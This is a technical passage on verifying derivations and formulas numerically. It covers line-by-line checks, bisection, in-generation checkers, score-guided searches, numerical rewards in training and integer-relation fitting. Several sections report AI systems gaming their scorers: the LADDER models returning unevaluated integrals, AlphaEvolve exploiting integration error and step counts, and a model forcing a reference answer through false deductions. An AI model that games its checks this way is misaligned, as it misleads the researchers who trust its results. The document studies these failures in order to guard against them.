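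| 3 | −e^(−a)/a + (2/a) [−e^(−a)/a + (1/a) ∫₀¹ e^(−ax) dx] | 0.1606 | 0.0808 |
| 4 | −e^(−a)/a + (2/a) [−e^(−a)/a + (1 − e^(−a))/a²] | 0.1606 | 0.0808 |
| 5 | −e^(−a)/a − 2e^(−a)/a + 2(1 − e^(−a))/a³ | 0.1606 | 0.0132 |
| 6 | 2/a³ − e^(−a)(1/a + 2/a + 2/a³) | 0.1606 | 0.0132 |

At a = 1 every line agrees, because 2/a and 2/a² are both 2. At a = 2 the value drops from 0.0808 to 0.0132 between lines 4 and 5, so the mistake is in that step. Line 6 is wrong too, but it follows correctly from line 5.

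Cancellation error can make a correct line look wrong. At a = 10⁻⁵, for instance, evaluating the closed form means subtracting two numbers near 2×10¹⁵ to get about 0.3333. The program should therefore repeat any failed comparison at higher precision.

### Bisection

The program can test every line if each takes a second to evaluate, but bisection is much faster if each contains an integral that takes an hour. Bisection starts with a first line that is right and a last line that is wrong, and evaluates the line in the middle. If that line is right, there is a faulty step after it, and if it is wrong, there is one before it. Repeating this on the half with the faulty step eventually leaves two neighbouring lines, the first right and the second wrong. This takes about log₂(n) evaluations for n lines, so a derivation of a thousand lines needs only ten besides the first and last. In the example,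 at a = 2, testing line 4 and then line 5 is enough.

Bisection always finds a faulty step, but not necessarily the earliest. Suppose the value changes at line 200, a second mistake restores it at line 300, and a third changes it permanently at line 800. Line 500 then has the right value, so the search moves to the later half and finds only the third mistake. Bisection also works only on lines that should all equal the same quantity. If a derivation proves several separate results and then combines them, each result needs its own search.

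### Errors that cancel

Two mistakes can cancel and leave a correct final formula. Suppose a model makes the slip in line 5 but reproduces the correct closed form from a textbook in line 6. At a = 2, line 5 then gives 0.0132 and every other line gives 0.0808. A check of the final formula passes, and bisection cannot start because the first and last lines agree. Comparing each line with the next reveals two faulty steps, from line 4 to line 5 and from line 5 to line 6.

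Language models sometimes force an answer in this way. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) gave models a student's faulty solution and a reference solution, and asked for a corrected version of the student's work. Qwen2.5-72B-Math often left the first mistake in place and added more false deductions, apparently to reach the reference answer. In one example, its correction contained several contradictory values of x, although the model could solve the same problem correctly on its own.

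A correct answer is therefore weak evidence for the lines that lead to it. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about proofs. If a proof goes from a to b and from b to c, showing that a implies c does not establish either step. This matters when someone wants to reuse an intermediate formula or apply the derivation to a problem whose answer nobody knows.

In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured how often correct answers come with unsound steps. They tested 29 models on Olympiad-level inequalities and used four model-based judges to check the steps. When they counted only correct answers with sound steps, accuracy fell by as much as 65.5 percentage points, and OpenAI's o1 scored 8 percent. Errors that cancel out explain only part of this drop, because the judges also rejected logical gaps and conclusions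 drawn from a few special cases. The judge for numerical calculations, which evaluates equations in code, agreed with human labels only 71 percent of the time, compared with 91 to 96 percent for the others.

Errors can also cancel within a single line. The correct expansion of (x + 2)(x + 3) is x² + 5x + 6, but at x = 1 both this and the incorrect x² + 6x + 5 equal 12. *Sketchpad* (2026), which describes a system for exact arithmetic with a small model, checks expansions at x = 1 and acknowledges that this catches any single wrong coefficient but can miss several that cancel. Checking a second value, such as x = 2, reveals the error here because the correct expansion equals 20 and the incorrect one equals 21.

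### Lines that need a different test

A definition can't be checked on its own because there is no second value to compare. If a derivation introduces b = 2/a, the program can only store the value of b and use it in later lines. If b should have been 2/a², the error will appear only when a later line connects b to something already defined. When a line is an equation to solve, the program has to substitute the claimed solution instead of a random number. For example, x² + 2x + 1 = 0 is false for almost every x, so the program has to test it at the claimed solution, x = −1.

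The two sides of an approximation differ even when the step is correct, so a checker can test the step by measuring how fast the remainder shrinks. For small a, J(a) is approximately 1/3 − a/4, and the largest omitted term is a²/10, so halving a should divide the remainder by about four. The table compares the correct approximation with one that has a wrong coefficient.

| Approximation | Remainder at a = 0.1 | Remainder at a = 0.05 | Ratio |
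|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 − a/4 (correct) | 0.00097 | 0.00025 | 3.9 |
| 1/3 − a/5 (wrong) | −0.0040 | −0.0023 | 1.8 |

At a = 0.05, the wrong approximation is within 0.7 percent of J(a), so it would pass a check with a one percent tolerance. Its remainder shrinks too slowly because it still contains an error proportional to a. At smaller values of a, the two ratios approach 4 and 2.

After a change of variable, the integrals should agree but the integrands generally don't. With u = ax, the integral becomes

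J(a) = (1/a³) ∫₀ᵃ u² e^(−u) du

The program should compare the complete integrals, including their limits, because the two integrands differ at x = 0.5 and u = 0.5 even though both lines are correct. This also catches the common mistake of leaving the upper limit at 1, which would give 0.0201 instead of 0.0808 at a = 2 but would make no difference at a = 1.

Some derivations have infinite quantities in their intermediate lines even though the final answer is finite. The integral of (e^(−x) − e^(−2x))/x from 0 to infinity is ln 2, or about 0.6931, but splitting it at the minus sign gives two infinite integrals. A program can still test the lines if it starts every integral at a small cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.001, the two parts are 6.332 and 5.639, and their difference is 0.692. The checker then has to track how each step changes the cutoff. Substituting u = 2x in the second integral gives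 the same integrand as in the first but doubles the cutoff to 0.002, so the difference is still 0.692. A derivation that leaves the second cutoff at 0.001 would wrongly give a difference of zero.

Other equations are true only under conditions given elsewhere in the text. *Automated Symbolic and Numerical Testing of DLMF Formulae using Computer Algebra Systems* (2021) tested formulas from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard online reference. Some correct formulas failed because they relied on a value fixed earlier in the text, and others because the software chose a different branch of a function with several possible values, such as the logarithm. For example, ln(z²) = 2 ln z holds for positive z, but at z = −1 the usual branch gives 0 on the left and 2πi on the right. The project also found a real misprint, a missing comma in a condition on one formula.

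The most serious limitation of checking each line is that it can miss a wrong physical premise. If a derivation starts from the wrong force law, every later line can follow correctly and pass. Claude made this kind of mistake in Schwartz's collision project when it carried over the central formula from a different physical system. Finding such a mistake requires a reference calculation that does not start from the same premise.

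Misunderstanding the physics seems to be more common than bad algebra. *PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) classified 100 wrong answers that Claude Opus 4.6 gave to Olympiad-level physics problems. Of these errors, 31 percent came from misunderstanding the physical situation, 25 percent from misapplying physical laws, 18 percent from algebraic mistakes and 6 percent from numerical ones. Line-by-line evaluation would therefore have had a good chance of finding only about a quarter of the errors. Many of the problems depended on diagrams, which may have increased the share of misunderstandings.

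*PRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, shows a similar pattern. Wrong formulas or concepts accounted for roughly 45 to 55 percent of most models' errors, and faulty derivations for about 8 to 13 percent. Derivation errors were more common in high-energy physics, where they made up 17 percent of GPT-5.4's errors.

A false statement can pass a check if the numbers that follow it are right. For example, a solution might state that kinetic energy is mass times speed squared, then correctly compute half that amount. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering reasoning, includes a test solution that misstates a rule but gives the numbers that the correct rule would produce. The solution passed every deterministic check, and only some of the language models judging it noticed the mistake.

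### Checking equations as the model writes them

In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer evaluate equations while a language model is still writing its solution. Their program extracts each equation once it is complete and splits chains of equalities into pairs. It skips very short claims and equations with a single symbol on one side, which are usually definitions. It also skips equations whose two sides contain different variables, because these are often conditions to solve. These rules can exclude equations worth checking, such as a result written as J = ….

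SymPy, a computer algebra library for Python, then evaluates both sides at sampled values of the variables. The check runs on an ordinary processor while the model continues on the graphics processor. An equation can hold, fail, be impossible to evaluate or take too long, and only a failure interrupts the model. The program then deletes everything after the faulty step and adds a short message, phrased as the model's own second thoughts, that gives the two conflicting values and proposes redoing the step. The message does not include the correct result. The program interrupts the model at most three times per question.

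The experiment used 2,700 easy to intermediate problems from ASyMOB, a symbolic mathematics benchmark. Three open-weight models attempted each problem five times with the checker and five times without it.

| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Reduction in wrong answers | Answers interrupted | Processor time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 14.9% | 53.1% | 24.6 ms |
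| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 5.5% | 41.5% | 24.7 ms |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 1.8% | 21.8% | 22.1 ms |

The checks made answers only 6 to 7 percent longer. Deleted text accounted for almost none of this increase, averaging between 1.4 and 15.6 tokens (short pieces of text). Qwen3-4B improved by only 1.4 percentage points, not much more than the stated uncertainty of 1.0 points in its score with checks. The number of problems it solved in all five attempts rose only from 254 to 255, while Qwen3-30B's rose from 796 to 958.

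To see whether the checks caused the improvement, the researchers ran the detector on the completed answers from the unchecked runs. Among answers with a failed equation, accuracy was 6.0 to 10.2 percentage points higher when the checker could intervene, while accuracy among the rest hardly changed. Qwen3-30B improved most on problems that it solved in some attempts but not others, which suggests that the checks mainly helped it carry out methods it had already learned.

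The detector found a failed equation in 22 to 72 percent of the wrong answers from the unchecked runs, depending on the model. With the checker on, 21 to 51 percent of those cases ended with a correct answer. The other cases show that repairing a derivation can be much harder than finding a fault in it, at least for these fairly small models.

A failed equation did not always mean a wrong answer. The detector flagged more than half of Qwen3-30B's unchecked answers, but only 37.6 percent of all the unchecked answers were wrong. At least 15 percent were flagged but correct. Some of these flags may have been false alarms, and others may have caught real errors that the model later fixed or cancelled out.

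*Catch It Where It Happens* states what the method cannot detect. The program tests each equation without reference to the problem or the preceding steps, so a misread question, a poor strategy or a correct calculation from a false premise can pass. If a problem asked for J(a) and the model integrated x e^(−ax) instead of x² e^(−ax), every line could hold. The program can also reject an equation that is true only under the problem's assumptions, and it may miss an error because it tests only sampled values.

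### Checking finished derivations in physics

Similar checks can help choose between several finished solutions. In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 50 solutions to each problem. A second instance of the model went through the different solutions step by step and wrote SymPy scripts to recompute the mathematics. It split a typical solution into about eight steps and used a script for 83 percent of them. In a cosmology problem, this exposed an integral that was wrong by a factor of σ.

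On the hardest problems, a single attempt was correct 29.3 percent of the time on average. Choosing the most common answer raised this to 36.4 percent, and choosing with the SymPy checks raised it to 54.5 percent. When the model graded the solutions without SymPy, it did no better than a single attempt. But the set had only 11 problems, and the SymPy checks' advantage over the most common answer came from two of them. On the 14 problems one level down, choosing the most common answer solved one more problem than choosing with the SymPy checks.

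The scripts worked well for algebra, derivatives and standard integrals, and partly for approximations and limits. They could not reliably check general tensor calculations or path integrals, which SymPy has no general way to represent. The checker sometimes penalised correct solutions because it could not verify these steps.

### Finding the first wrong step by reading

A language model can also read the derivation to look for the first wrong step, checking premises and verbal arguments as well as equations. Earlier models were poor at this. Srivatsa and colleagues found that GPT-4o identified the first wrong step in 39.3 percent of incorrect solutions to fairly advanced mathematics problems, and in 43.7 percent when it also had a reference solution. Models that could solve a problem were not much better at finding the mistake in someone else's solution to it.

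*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test. Experts spent more than 500 hours reviewing 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent competition problems. A range of models, including those three, then had to identify the first mistake in each solution or report that there was none. The score averages the success rates on correct and incorrect solutions, so a model that calls everything correct gets only 50 percent. GPT-5 scored 70.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5 percent. Weaker models marked nearly every step as correct.

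Wang, Wu and colleagues tested newer models on 350 Olympiad-style and 200 university-level proofs. The table shows how often each model correctly judged whether a proof was valid, and how often it gave the exact answer (the first wrong step, or "correct" for a valid proof).

| Method | Olympiad: validity | Olympiad: exact | University: validity | University: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reading | 88.3% | 72.3% | 87.0% | 75.0% |
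| Claude Opus 4.6, reading | 89.1% | 71.7% | 77.0% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading | 82.9% | 70.9% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with *FaithSieve* | 93.7% | 81.4% | 92.5% | 84.5% |

The models were better at recognising a bad proof than at finding where it first failed. GPT-4o wrote all the proofs, so the results may not apply to the subtler mistakes of newer models.

*FaithSieve* improves on reading by splitting each written step into smaller ones and testing the suspicious ones separately. It checks purely numerical claims with SymPy and many others with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Without the smaller steps, GPT-5.4's exact score on the Olympiad proofs fell to 60.9 percent, which is worse than reading alone. When the system accepted formal statements that did not closely match the original claims, the score was 70.9 percent. A numerical check can fail in the same way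 if the program evaluates a different line from the one the model wrote.

Models that check a derivation sometimes place the first error too late. In one example from *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026), the first error was a false claim about signs in step 2, but a tutor based on GPT-4 placed it in step 3, even though it could solve the problem itself. Srivatsa and colleagues also found that models tended to place misunderstandings of the question much later than they occurred.

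None of these experiments compares reading with numerical evaluation on the same physics derivations, but the two methods have different weaknesses and work well together. A program can first evaluate every equation that has two sides to compare. A person or a second model can then read the definitions, the premises and any steps the program skipped, starting with how the derivation translates the problem into its first equation.

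## Numerical scores that guide a model's search for a formula

A numerical check can run during the search for a formula as well as at the end. A program scores each candidate by its distance from the reference value, and the scores determine what the model tries next. The score can also serve as a reward when training a model. In both cases, wrong formulas get many chances to pass, and the search may find a formula that exploits a weakness in the scoring program instead of a correct one.

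### More candidates, more accidental passes

Suppose a search produces 500 wrong formulas, and each has a probability q of matching the reference by coincidence. If the candidates are independent, the risk for the whole search is:

| q | Wrong formulas that pass, on average | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0005 | 0.05% |

A check that is good enough for one formula can therefore be too weak for a search. If coincidence is the only worry, requiring a few more matching digits solves the problem. To offset 500 candidates, q has to be 500 times smaller, and three extra digits are enough if each one cuts q by a factor of ten.

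In a guided search, though, the candidates are not independent, because most are edited versions of earlier candidates with good scores. The wrong ones therefore tend to get closer to the reference as the search goes on, which makes a near-miss much more likely than among random guesses.

Ranking candidates by score can also select a wrong answer when the reference is inexact. With the ten-strip quadrature of the coin integral as its reference, a search that kept the closest candidate would have picked 1/496 over the correct value, 1/495. The scorer should treat differences smaller than the reference's error as ties.

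### The cosmic-string integral

The gravitational-wave calculation by Brenner and colleagues, which supplied the integral C(N) used earlier to compare test points, is a detailed example of a score-guided search. It concerns cosmic strings, hypothetical line-like defects that may have formed in the early universe. The power that a loop of string radiates in its Nth harmonic is a known factor times

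I(N, α) = ∫ f_N(e₁) f_N(e₂) dΩ

f_N(t) = [1 − (−1)ᴺ cos(Nπt)] / (1 − t²)

The integral runs over all directions on a sphere. For each direction, e₁ and e₂ are the cosines of its angles to two fixed axes separated by an angle α.

The numerator and denominator of f_N both vanish at t = ±1. The function approaches zero there, but a program that evaluates the fraction divides zero by zero at those points and has cancellation error near them. The function also has a narrow peak near each end. For N = 20, the peaks reach about 23, while f_N stays below about 2 near t = 0. Standard numerical integration is therefore unreliable, and computing the reference requires special care.

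*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports an earlier partial solution, in which GPT-5 Pro derived an analytic result that confirmed a physicist's previous simulations but left the case of general α for later.

### Scoring about 600 candidates

Brenner and colleagues combined Gemini Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, with a tree search. Each node of the tree held a mathematical expression in LaTeX and a Python function to evaluate it. A scoring program ran the function at random parameter values and calculated the absolute difference between its output and a high-precision numerical integral. When the code crashed or gave a wrong value, the program added the error message and the size of the error to the model's context for the next attempt. A selection rule divided the effort between branches with good scores and branches that the search had hardly explored.

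The search covered about 600 candidates, and the harness rejected more than 80 percent for algebraic errors or numerical divergence. If q were 0.01, that many rejections would imply that several wrong formulas survived. The description of the harness gives neither a tolerance nor a number of test points, so q is unknown. An accidental pass is still unlikely, because the final solution agrees with direct integration over a range of N and α, and several different derivations lead to the same function.

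A Python function that integrated numerically would also have earned an excellent score. The prompt asked for a closed form, and a later prompt ruled out numerical integration. HorizonMath also screens submissions for this shortcut.

Once the search had found a solution, the researchers added that method to the prompt with an instruction not to use it. This produced six methods in all:

| Methods | Approach | Computing time grows as | At large N |
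|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Expand f_N in powers of t | N² | Unstable |
| 4 | Solve a matrix equation for Legendre coefficients | N | Stable |
| 5 | Compute Legendre coefficients one after another | N | Stable |
| 6 | Expand f_N in Gegenbauer polynomials | N | Stable |

The first three methods are mathematically valid but involve huge terms that nearly cancel. At N = 20 the largest terms are about 10²⁶, so double precision would leave no correct digits. Method 2 failed at this value in the published comparison. The model's code for one power-series solution uses at least 60 digits to avoid this loss of precision. Some of the pruned branches may therefore have contained correct formulas whose code kept too few digits.

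Method 6 avoids the difficulty by using Gegenbauer polynomials, a family for which the natural weighting factor is 1 − t². This factor cancels the denominator of f_N, and the remaining integrals are standard. A theorem about integrals on spheres then gives

I(N, α) = 4π Σⱼ C₂ⱼ² P₂ⱼ(cos α) / (4j + 1)

where j runs from 0 to infinity and the P₂ⱼ are Legendre polynomials. The first coefficient, C₀, is the integral C(N) = ½ Cin(2πN). For N = 1 and α = 90°, the first three terms are 18.668 − 2.484 + 0.021 = 16.205, and the rest change the total by less than 0.0001.

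### The missing factor and the human hand-off

The search produced a version of Method 6 that was not yet in its final form, because it still expressed every coefficient as an infinite sum. A researcher then gave the results so far to a larger version of Deep Think in a new session and asked it to verify the proofs and look for simplifications. The model found that Methods 5 and 6 were equivalent and used this to replace each infinite sum with C₀ and a finite sum.

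According to the paper's abstract, the AI solved the problem autonomously, but the paper describes this step as a hand-off between human and AI "rather than a fully autonomous pipeline". The result is also not a closed form by HorizonMath's rule, because I(N, α) is still an infinite sum over j, even though the coefficients are finite expressions in named functions.

In the same session, the larger model found a mistake in Method 5. The correct recurrence is

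4(2j² − j) C₂ⱼ / (4j + 1) = a quantity computed from N and the earlier coefficients

and the original version had missed the 4j + 1 in the denominator. Without it, C₂ would be a fifth of its correct value. For N = 1 and α = 90°, the integral would come out at about 18.6 instead of 16.2, an error of 15 percent.

Code that followed the faulty recurrence should have failed a high-precision comparison by a wide margin. The code may have been correct and only the written derivation wrong, or the mistake may have entered when a person or model wrote up the method after scoring. The paper contains no explanation of the discrepancy. The harness scored the number returned by the Python function, and its description mentions no check of that function against the accompanying LaTeX. A good score was therefore direct evidence for the code but only indirect evidence for the derivation.

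### An asymptotic formula guided by a mismatch

Brenner and colleagues also asked Deep Think for a simpler formula for large N. Its first answer contained only the leading term, and comparison with numerical values showed that this was not accurate enough. They asked for the next term, which came as an infinite series, and further prompting turned the series into a short expression:

I(N, α) ≈ (4π / sin²α) [γ + ln(Nπ sin α) + cos α ln tan(α/2)]

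The correction matters even when N is large. If the brackets contained only γ + ln(Nπ), the result at N = 1,000 and α = 45° would be about 13 percent too high, because the omitted part stays constant while the logarithm grows slowly. Even the full formula is inaccurate at small N. For example, it gives 21.6 for N = 1 and α = 90°, a third above the correct 16.2.

The paper's plots compare the approximate formula with the Method 6 series at N = 10, 100 and 1,000. This tests the step from the series to the formula, but a mistake in the series would affect both.

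The printed derivation contains another slip that a test of the final formula cannot detect. Near the end, it combines two terms whose coefficients should be π/sin²(α/2) and π/cos²(α/2), but it prints 2π instead of π in both. The next line has the right total. Evaluating each line at α = 90° exposes both faulty steps, since the value doubles on one line and halves on the next.

### Numerical rewards in training

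A score can also change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) used quadrature to provide the reward for small models learning symbolic integration. A language model turned a set of difficult integrals into thousands of mostly easier variants. The small models trained only on these variants, and no one had to supply worked solutions.

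To test an answer, the verifier drew five random points between −10 and 10 and placed an interval of length 0.1 around each. It integrated the original function numerically over each interval and compared the result with the value from the model's antiderivative. The answer passed if the relative difference was at most 10⁻² on all five. The verifier replaced any point that landed near a singularity, and it stopped each attempt after two seconds, with up to three retries.

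Early in the project, models passed the check by returning the integral unevaluated. The verifier then compared the integral with itself, so the two numbers were identical and a smaller tolerance would not have helped. Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to reject this and other degenerate answers.

The training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 1 to 82 percent on 100 undergraduate-level integrals. Without the easier variants, its score never exceeded 3 percent and soon fell to zero. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 50 to 73 percent on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. Further training on variants of the questions it had failed raised its score to 90 percent.

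A wrong answer can still pass a check on five random intervals. For the integral of |x|, the answer x²/2 is right for positive x but has the wrong sign for negative x. It passes if all five intervals fall where x is positive, which happens about 3 percent of the time. In 100 tries with new intervals each time, it would have a 96 percent chance of passing at least once.

False passes matter in the last stage of training, where a question counted as solved if any answer during 100 training steps passed the verifier. Simonds and Yoshiyama guarded against them by comparing the final exam results with the official solutions. An occasional false reward does little harm in training, since the same answer usually fails the check. An exploit that passes every time is much worse, because training steadily makes it more common.

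Later work has used stricter comparisons, such as the 10⁻⁶ tolerance in the physics training set by Woodward and colleagues. Fewer wrong answers pass by accident this way, but any mistakes in their model-written reference code would lead to wrong answers being rewarded and right ones penalised.

### When a search exploits the scorer

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, evolves computer programs. A language model edits the programs with the best scores, an evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the best of those become the starting point for the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 problems, most of which involve finding an object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. In AlphaEvolve's usual mode, each program is itself a search method that can try millions of objects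 within its time limit, so there are far more chances to find a flaw in the evaluator than calls to the language model.

On one problem, AlphaEvolve repeatedly got impossibly high scores. The task was to find a function f that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. For each shift t between 0 and 1, the overlap is the integral of f(x)f(x + t). The score was the smallest of these overlaps divided by the square of the integral of |f|. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the evaluator's numerical integration.

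For example, suppose a program estimates the area under sin²(10πx) between 0 and 1 by cutting it into ten strips. The function is zero at every point the program uses, so the estimate is zero, although the true area is 1/2. Any score that divides by this estimate becomes infinite. A person choosing functions for other reasons would rarely pick this one, but a search that selects for high scores strongly favors it.

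Mathematicians had already proved that the true ratio cannot exceed 0.411, so any higher score had to be false. Without such a bound, a moderately inflated score could have looked like a new record.

For a future attempt, Georgiev and colleagues suggest allowing only bounded step functions with a fixed step width. The overlap of such a function with its shifted copy changes linearly between whole-step shifts. A program can therefore find the smallest overlap exactly from a finite number of sums, so there is no integration error to exploit. The researchers did not rerun this problem, but the same restriction led to better bounds on several related ones.

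Conditions that must hold everywhere create a similar weakness. If a function must never be negative, an evaluator that tests a thousand points will miss a dip below zero between two of them, and a search may find such functions. For a problem of this kind, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast evaluator with floating-point arithmetic and a slower, more reliable one with exact fractions. A practical compromise is to search with a fast evaluator and recheck the best results with a better one. Georgiev and colleagues did this for a problem about the largest and smallest values of polynomials on a circle, repeating the evaluation on a finer grid after the search. For areas covered by overlapping triangles, they compared results from a geometry library with estimates from random or dense grid sampling.

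### Exact answers from approximate scores

A theorem can sometimes turn an approximate solution into an exact one. The kissing problem asks how many unit spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known number in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593. Its score added up the overlaps between spheres. Rounding kept the total from reaching exactly zero, but a total below about 10⁻²⁰ was small enough to prove that an exact arrangement exists.

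For another problem, about spreading points evenly over a sphere, the evaluator accepted errors below 10⁻⁸. Georgiev and colleagues call those results high-precision candidates and leave to future work the proof that exact solutions exist nearby.

An evaluator's tolerance can end up in the answer. One task was to stack n identical blocks so that the top one extends as far as possible past the edge of a table. The limit is half the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, measured in block lengths. AlphaEvolve found the right formula but subtracted twice the evaluator's tolerance from every position, because the evaluator rejected stacks too close to toppling. Anyone who reads this program can see where the extra term comes from and remove it, but such an artefact would be much harder to recognise in an unfamiliar formula.

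When a formula gives an exact whole number, it can be checked against a direct count without a tolerance. In a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional construction using arithmetic modulo a prime p. Deep Think then derived a formula for the size of the set, p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8, which holds when p leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 4. For p = 5, the formula and a direct count of the points both give 53. Georgiev and colleagues made this comparison for several primes before AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, helped confirm a result of this kind with a formal proof. In four dimensions, they checked the proof by hand because the derivation gave only an approximate formula, which left no exact number to compare.

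### Designing the score

A score can also reward the wrong thing without any numerical error. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a quantity that decreases as a procedure simplifies a geometric shape, which could help prove that the procedure always ends. In the first few runs, the system exploited information that revealed how many steps had happened, such as the number of certain geometric objects created so far. The negative of a step count decreases at every step, whether or not the shape is getting simpler. Adjusting the inputs and scoring rules until they matched the mathematical goal took more time than any other part of the project.

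*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), by the team behind the cosmic-string search system, similarly concludes that inventing a suitable score for a new scientific problem takes considerable expertise and creativity, and that users have to revise the score as they go. The basic score for I(N, α) was simple because the integral already defined the right answer, but the researchers still had to add instructions about which kinds of solution would count.

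## Formulas fitted to digits and tests on held-out points

A score-guided search proposes formulas and compares each one with the reference value. Sometimes a program can instead recover the formula from the digits of the reference value. This requires many digits of the value and a good guess about which constants the formula contains. A formula found this way will match the digits used to find it even if it is wrong, so checking it requires digits or test points that the fit did not use.

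### Recovering a formula from four digits

An integer-relation algorithm takes real numbers x₁, …, xₙ and looks for whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ, not all zero, such that

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ = 0

The two standard algorithms are PSLQ and LLL. Barrera, Dersy and colleagues (2025), in *Analytic Regression of Feynman Integrals from High-Precision Numerical Sampling*, illustrate LLL with the integral

f = −∫₀¹∫₀¹ [ln(1 − uv) + v ln(1 − u)] / (uv) du dv

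Its value is about 2.847. Suppose the answer combines π² ≈ 9.870 and ζ(3) ≈ 1.202, where ζ(3) is the sum of 1/k³ over all positive whole numbers k. Each of the three values, multiplied by 1,000, starts a row of a matrix:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2847, 1, 0, 0 | 0, −6, 1, 6 |
| Row 2 | 9870, 0, 1, 0 | 3, −11, 5, −15 |
| Row 3 | 1202, 0, 0, 1 | 62, 4, −2, 7 |

LLL adds and subtracts whole multiples of the rows to make their entries small. The last three entries of each new row give the number of copies of f, π² and ζ(3) in it, and the first entry is the combined value of those copies in thousandths. The new row 1 therefore means −6f + π² + 6ζ(3) = 0, or f = π²/6 + ζ(3), which is correct.

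But row 2 also contains a plausible relation, because its total is 0.003 and rounding the three inputs to four digits could have caused an error of up to 0.0155. Setting the total to zero gives f = (5π² − 15ζ(3))/11, which is about 2.847015. The true value is 2.846991, so both formulas give 2.847 to four digits.

### Counting accidental relations

The false formula is no surprise, because there are many ways to combine three numbers. If each of n coefficients can be any whole number from −H to H, there are (2H + 1)ⁿ combinations. With D digits of precision, roughly one in 10ᴰ of them will come out as zero by chance, so the expected number of accidental relations is about

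(2H + 1)ⁿ / 10ᴰ

To make accidents rare, D has to be well above n log₁₀(2H + 1). Each additional digit makes them ten times rarer.

| Numbers in the relation (n) | Largest coefficient (H) | n log₁₀(2H + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 33.0 |
| 50 | 966,420,105 | 464.3 |

The true relation for f has coefficients no larger than 6, so four digits are just enough to find it. The false relation has a coefficient of 15, which is too large for four digits to rule out a coincidental match. The count n includes the unknown value. These digit requirements assume that the constants were fixed in advance, so someone who tries a hundred sets of constants needs two more digits.

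The last row of the table comes from an experiment in *The PSLQ Algorithm for Empirical Data* (2017). A common estimate of the digits needed, n log₁₀ H, gave 450, but PSLQ failed to find the correct relation at that precision. With errors below 10⁻⁴⁸⁷, it always returned the same relation. *Parallel Integer Relation Detection* puts the precision PSLQ usually needs at about 15 percent above the theoretical minimum.

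*The Ramanujan Library* (2024) turns the counting argument into a score. It adds the number of binary digits in the coefficients to the number of coefficients, then divides the number of binary digits of precision by that sum. A score near 1 means that the relation is probably accidental, and in experiments with PSLQ a score of 2 comfortably separated accidental relations from significant ones. Four decimal digits are about 13.3 binary digits, so the false relation for f scores 0.95 and the true one scores 1.3, which is still too low to trust. With seven decimal digits the true relation would score 2.3.

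As PSLQ runs, it forms smaller and smaller combinations of the inputs, and when it reaches a relation, the smallest combination suddenly drops to about the working precision. According to *Approximate expressions for mathematical constants from PSLQ algorithm* (2009), the size of this drop can serve as a confidence level. A small drop suggests that the relation may be an artefact of too few digits.

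With enough precision, a failed PSLQ search can rule out every formula that combines the chosen constants with small coefficients. This is possible because the algorithm gives a lower bound at each step on the size of any relation, as *Extending the PSLQ Algorithm to Algebraic Integer Relations* (2018) explains.

### Held-out digits and held-out points

A single constant such as f has no parameters to vary, so the only new data are more digits. Acres and Broadhurst (2021), in *Empirical determinations of Feynman integrals using integer relation algorithms*, recommend computing more digits after a fit and checking that the relation stays the same. For f, two more digits are enough to reject the false formula, since 2.84702 differs from 2.84699. A relation that still holds after hundreds of extra digits is almost certainly true, but the agreement is a proof only if a theorem rules out a smaller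 nonzero difference.

When the answer is a function, extra digits at one point may not help at all. Consider

g(x) = ∫₀ˣ ln(1 + t) dt = (1 + x) ln(1 + x) − x

At x = 2 an integer-relation search would find g = 3 ln 3 − 2, which is exactly right. But the 3 could stand for 1 + x, for x² − 1 or for the constant 3, and the 2 could be x or a constant:

| Candidate | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + x) ln(1 + x) − x | 1.2958 | 2.5452 |
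| 3 ln(1 + x) − 2 | 1.2958 | 2.1589 |
| (x² − 1) ln(1 + x) − x | 1.2958 | 8.0904 |

All three candidates agree to every digit at x = 2, but three digits at x = 3 are enough to distinguish them. A held-out point is a test point that played no part in finding or selecting the formula. Here x = 3 is held out only if the checker chose one candidate beforehand. If the checker evaluates all three at x = 3 and keeps the one that matches, that point was used to select the formula, and the final test needs another value of x.

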